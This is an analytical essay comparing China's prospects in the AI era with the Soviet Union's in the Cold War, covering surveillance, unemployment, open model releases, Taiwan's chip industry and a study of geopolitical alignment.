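Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, once suggested that the Soviet Union "might well have won the Cold War" if its leaders had been able to collect and analyse data as Amazon does. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay in The National Interest from about 2019, quotes him in arguing that AI could help autocracies escape their supposed destiny to fail.

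He is probably wrong about planning. Neither Glushkov's network nor better computers would have made Soviet managers' reports honest. Amazon's data are useful largely because customers reveal what they want by paying for it. China already has hundreds of millions of such customers, so it does not need to replace markets with AI and would lose a great deal if it tried.

Schmidt's argument is stronger when applied to surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Their users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for tools to monitor social media and track the movements of Uyghurs, the largest minority in Xinjiang. The requests show that some officials want such tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work.

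China was already one of the most heavily surveilled countries in November 2022, when a deadly fire in Xinjiang set off protests in many cities against Covid lockdowns. Surveillance helped the police find participants afterwards, but it did not stop the crowds from forming. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. In Kuran's terms, better monitoring raises people's thresholds for joining a protest, but it also gives them another reason to hide their opinions, so a government that watches its citizens closely may still misjudge how many of them want it gone.

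AI could also weaken the Party by putting people out of work. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay by Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, cites World Bank data in which AI could affect about 40 per cent of Chinese workers and over 60 per cent of American ones. Those figures suggest greater upheaval in the United States, but workers exposed to AI will not necessarily lose their jobs, and young Chinese graduates are already struggling. Official unemployment among those aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached almost 19 per cent in August 2025. Educated young people in the cities led the protests of 1989.

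Automation would be more welcome in the factories, where the workforce is ageing. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide. If machines can replace the workers China is losing, the country might escape the diminishing returns that slowed Soviet growth.

The Party's control over the technology is incomplete. Chinese models go through government review before release, and the state has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Yet Graylin thinks that neither Beijing nor Washington knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. DeepSeek also let anyone download its model, and a month later the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions about Tiananmen. Few people in China are likely to run such a model at home, so the immediate threat to censorship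 is small, but the Party can't recall a model once people have copied it.

For the next few years, AI seems more likely to strengthen the Party than to undermine it, because China already has models good enough for surveillance and censorship. Graylin estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to three months, less than half of Epoch's average estimate. Mass unemployment and systems that nobody can control could threaten the Party, but those dangers would come mostly from more powerful AI.

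An American lead could provoke China without weakening its government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) considers it rational for Beijing to fear a rival that is likely to build AGI first. He thinks China might respond by taking control of the seas around Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there instead of invading. The Soviet Union could not have closed its computing gap by seizing a nearby island, so a technological lead over China is more dangerous to pursue than one over the Soviet Union was. Ferguson recommends a new détente based on AI arms control.

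### Friends and enemies in 1980 and 2024

China's position abroad also differs from the Soviet Union's. Fan (2026), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, used a language model with web search to list 373,020 events between countries from 1960 to 2024, such as treaties, sanctions and wars. The model scored each event from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. Fan averaged the scores by year for each pair of countries, giving events less weight as they age. When trained assistants scored a sample of 200 cases without seeing the model's answers, their scores matched the model's about as well as they matched one another's.

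Fan then mapped the major countries so that those with similar foreign relations appear close together. In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union were at the centers of separate groups, with China between them but nearer to the West. Moscow therefore faced both the world's richest countries and its most populous one. By 2024 the United States, its main European allies, Japan, Australia and South Korea formed a tight group, with China and Russia outside it. India was in between, and Turkey, Brazil and Mexico linked the groups.

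China therefore faces a stronger opposing coalition than its trade figures might suggest, but there are also more countries that deal with both sides, and these would be hard to recruit into isolating it. China has fewer dependent states than the Soviet Union had, which limits its power over other governments but leaves fewer that could desert it.

The data also allow a rough estimate of how much isolation might harm China's economy. Fan estimates that a lasting improvement in a country's foreign relations of one standard deviation, about the size of Russia's deterioration between 2005 and 2015, goes with about 10 per cent higher output per head after 25 years. If the effect works equally in reverse, a similar deterioration would slow China's growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and over 25 years its economy would fall from 65 to about 59 per cent of the size of America's. A complete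 break in trade could do much more damage, but Fan's average across many countries is a poor guide to anything so extreme.

### Whether a declared aim would hurt reformers

Fan's score for American-Soviet relations begins to recover in the mid-1980s, at the time of Gorbachev's reforms. Because the two coincided, the data cannot show which made the other possible. They do show that Gorbachev made his riskiest changes, from holding contested elections to giving up control of Eastern Europe, while the outside threat was shrinking.

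Supporters of a declared aim can point out that Reagan told the British Parliament in June 1982 that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history". The Politburo still chose Gorbachev less than three years later, so hostile words evidently did not rule out a reformer. But Reagan was making a prediction, and by late 1989 his negotiations and Bush's assurances had given Gorbachev reason to feel safe.

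A Chinese reformer would face colleagues who have studied the Soviet collapse. Document No. 9 already attributes calls for constitutional government and a free press to "Western anti-China forces". If Washington announced that it wanted the Party gone, hardliners could quote it against anyone who proposed such reforms for domestic reasons. Xi may believe the worst about America whatever it says, but the officials who choose his successor may be less certain. Gorbachev could tell the Politburo that concessions would ease tensions abroad and free money for the economy. A Chinese leader could hardly promise the same if the United States had said it would keep up the pressure until the Party fell.
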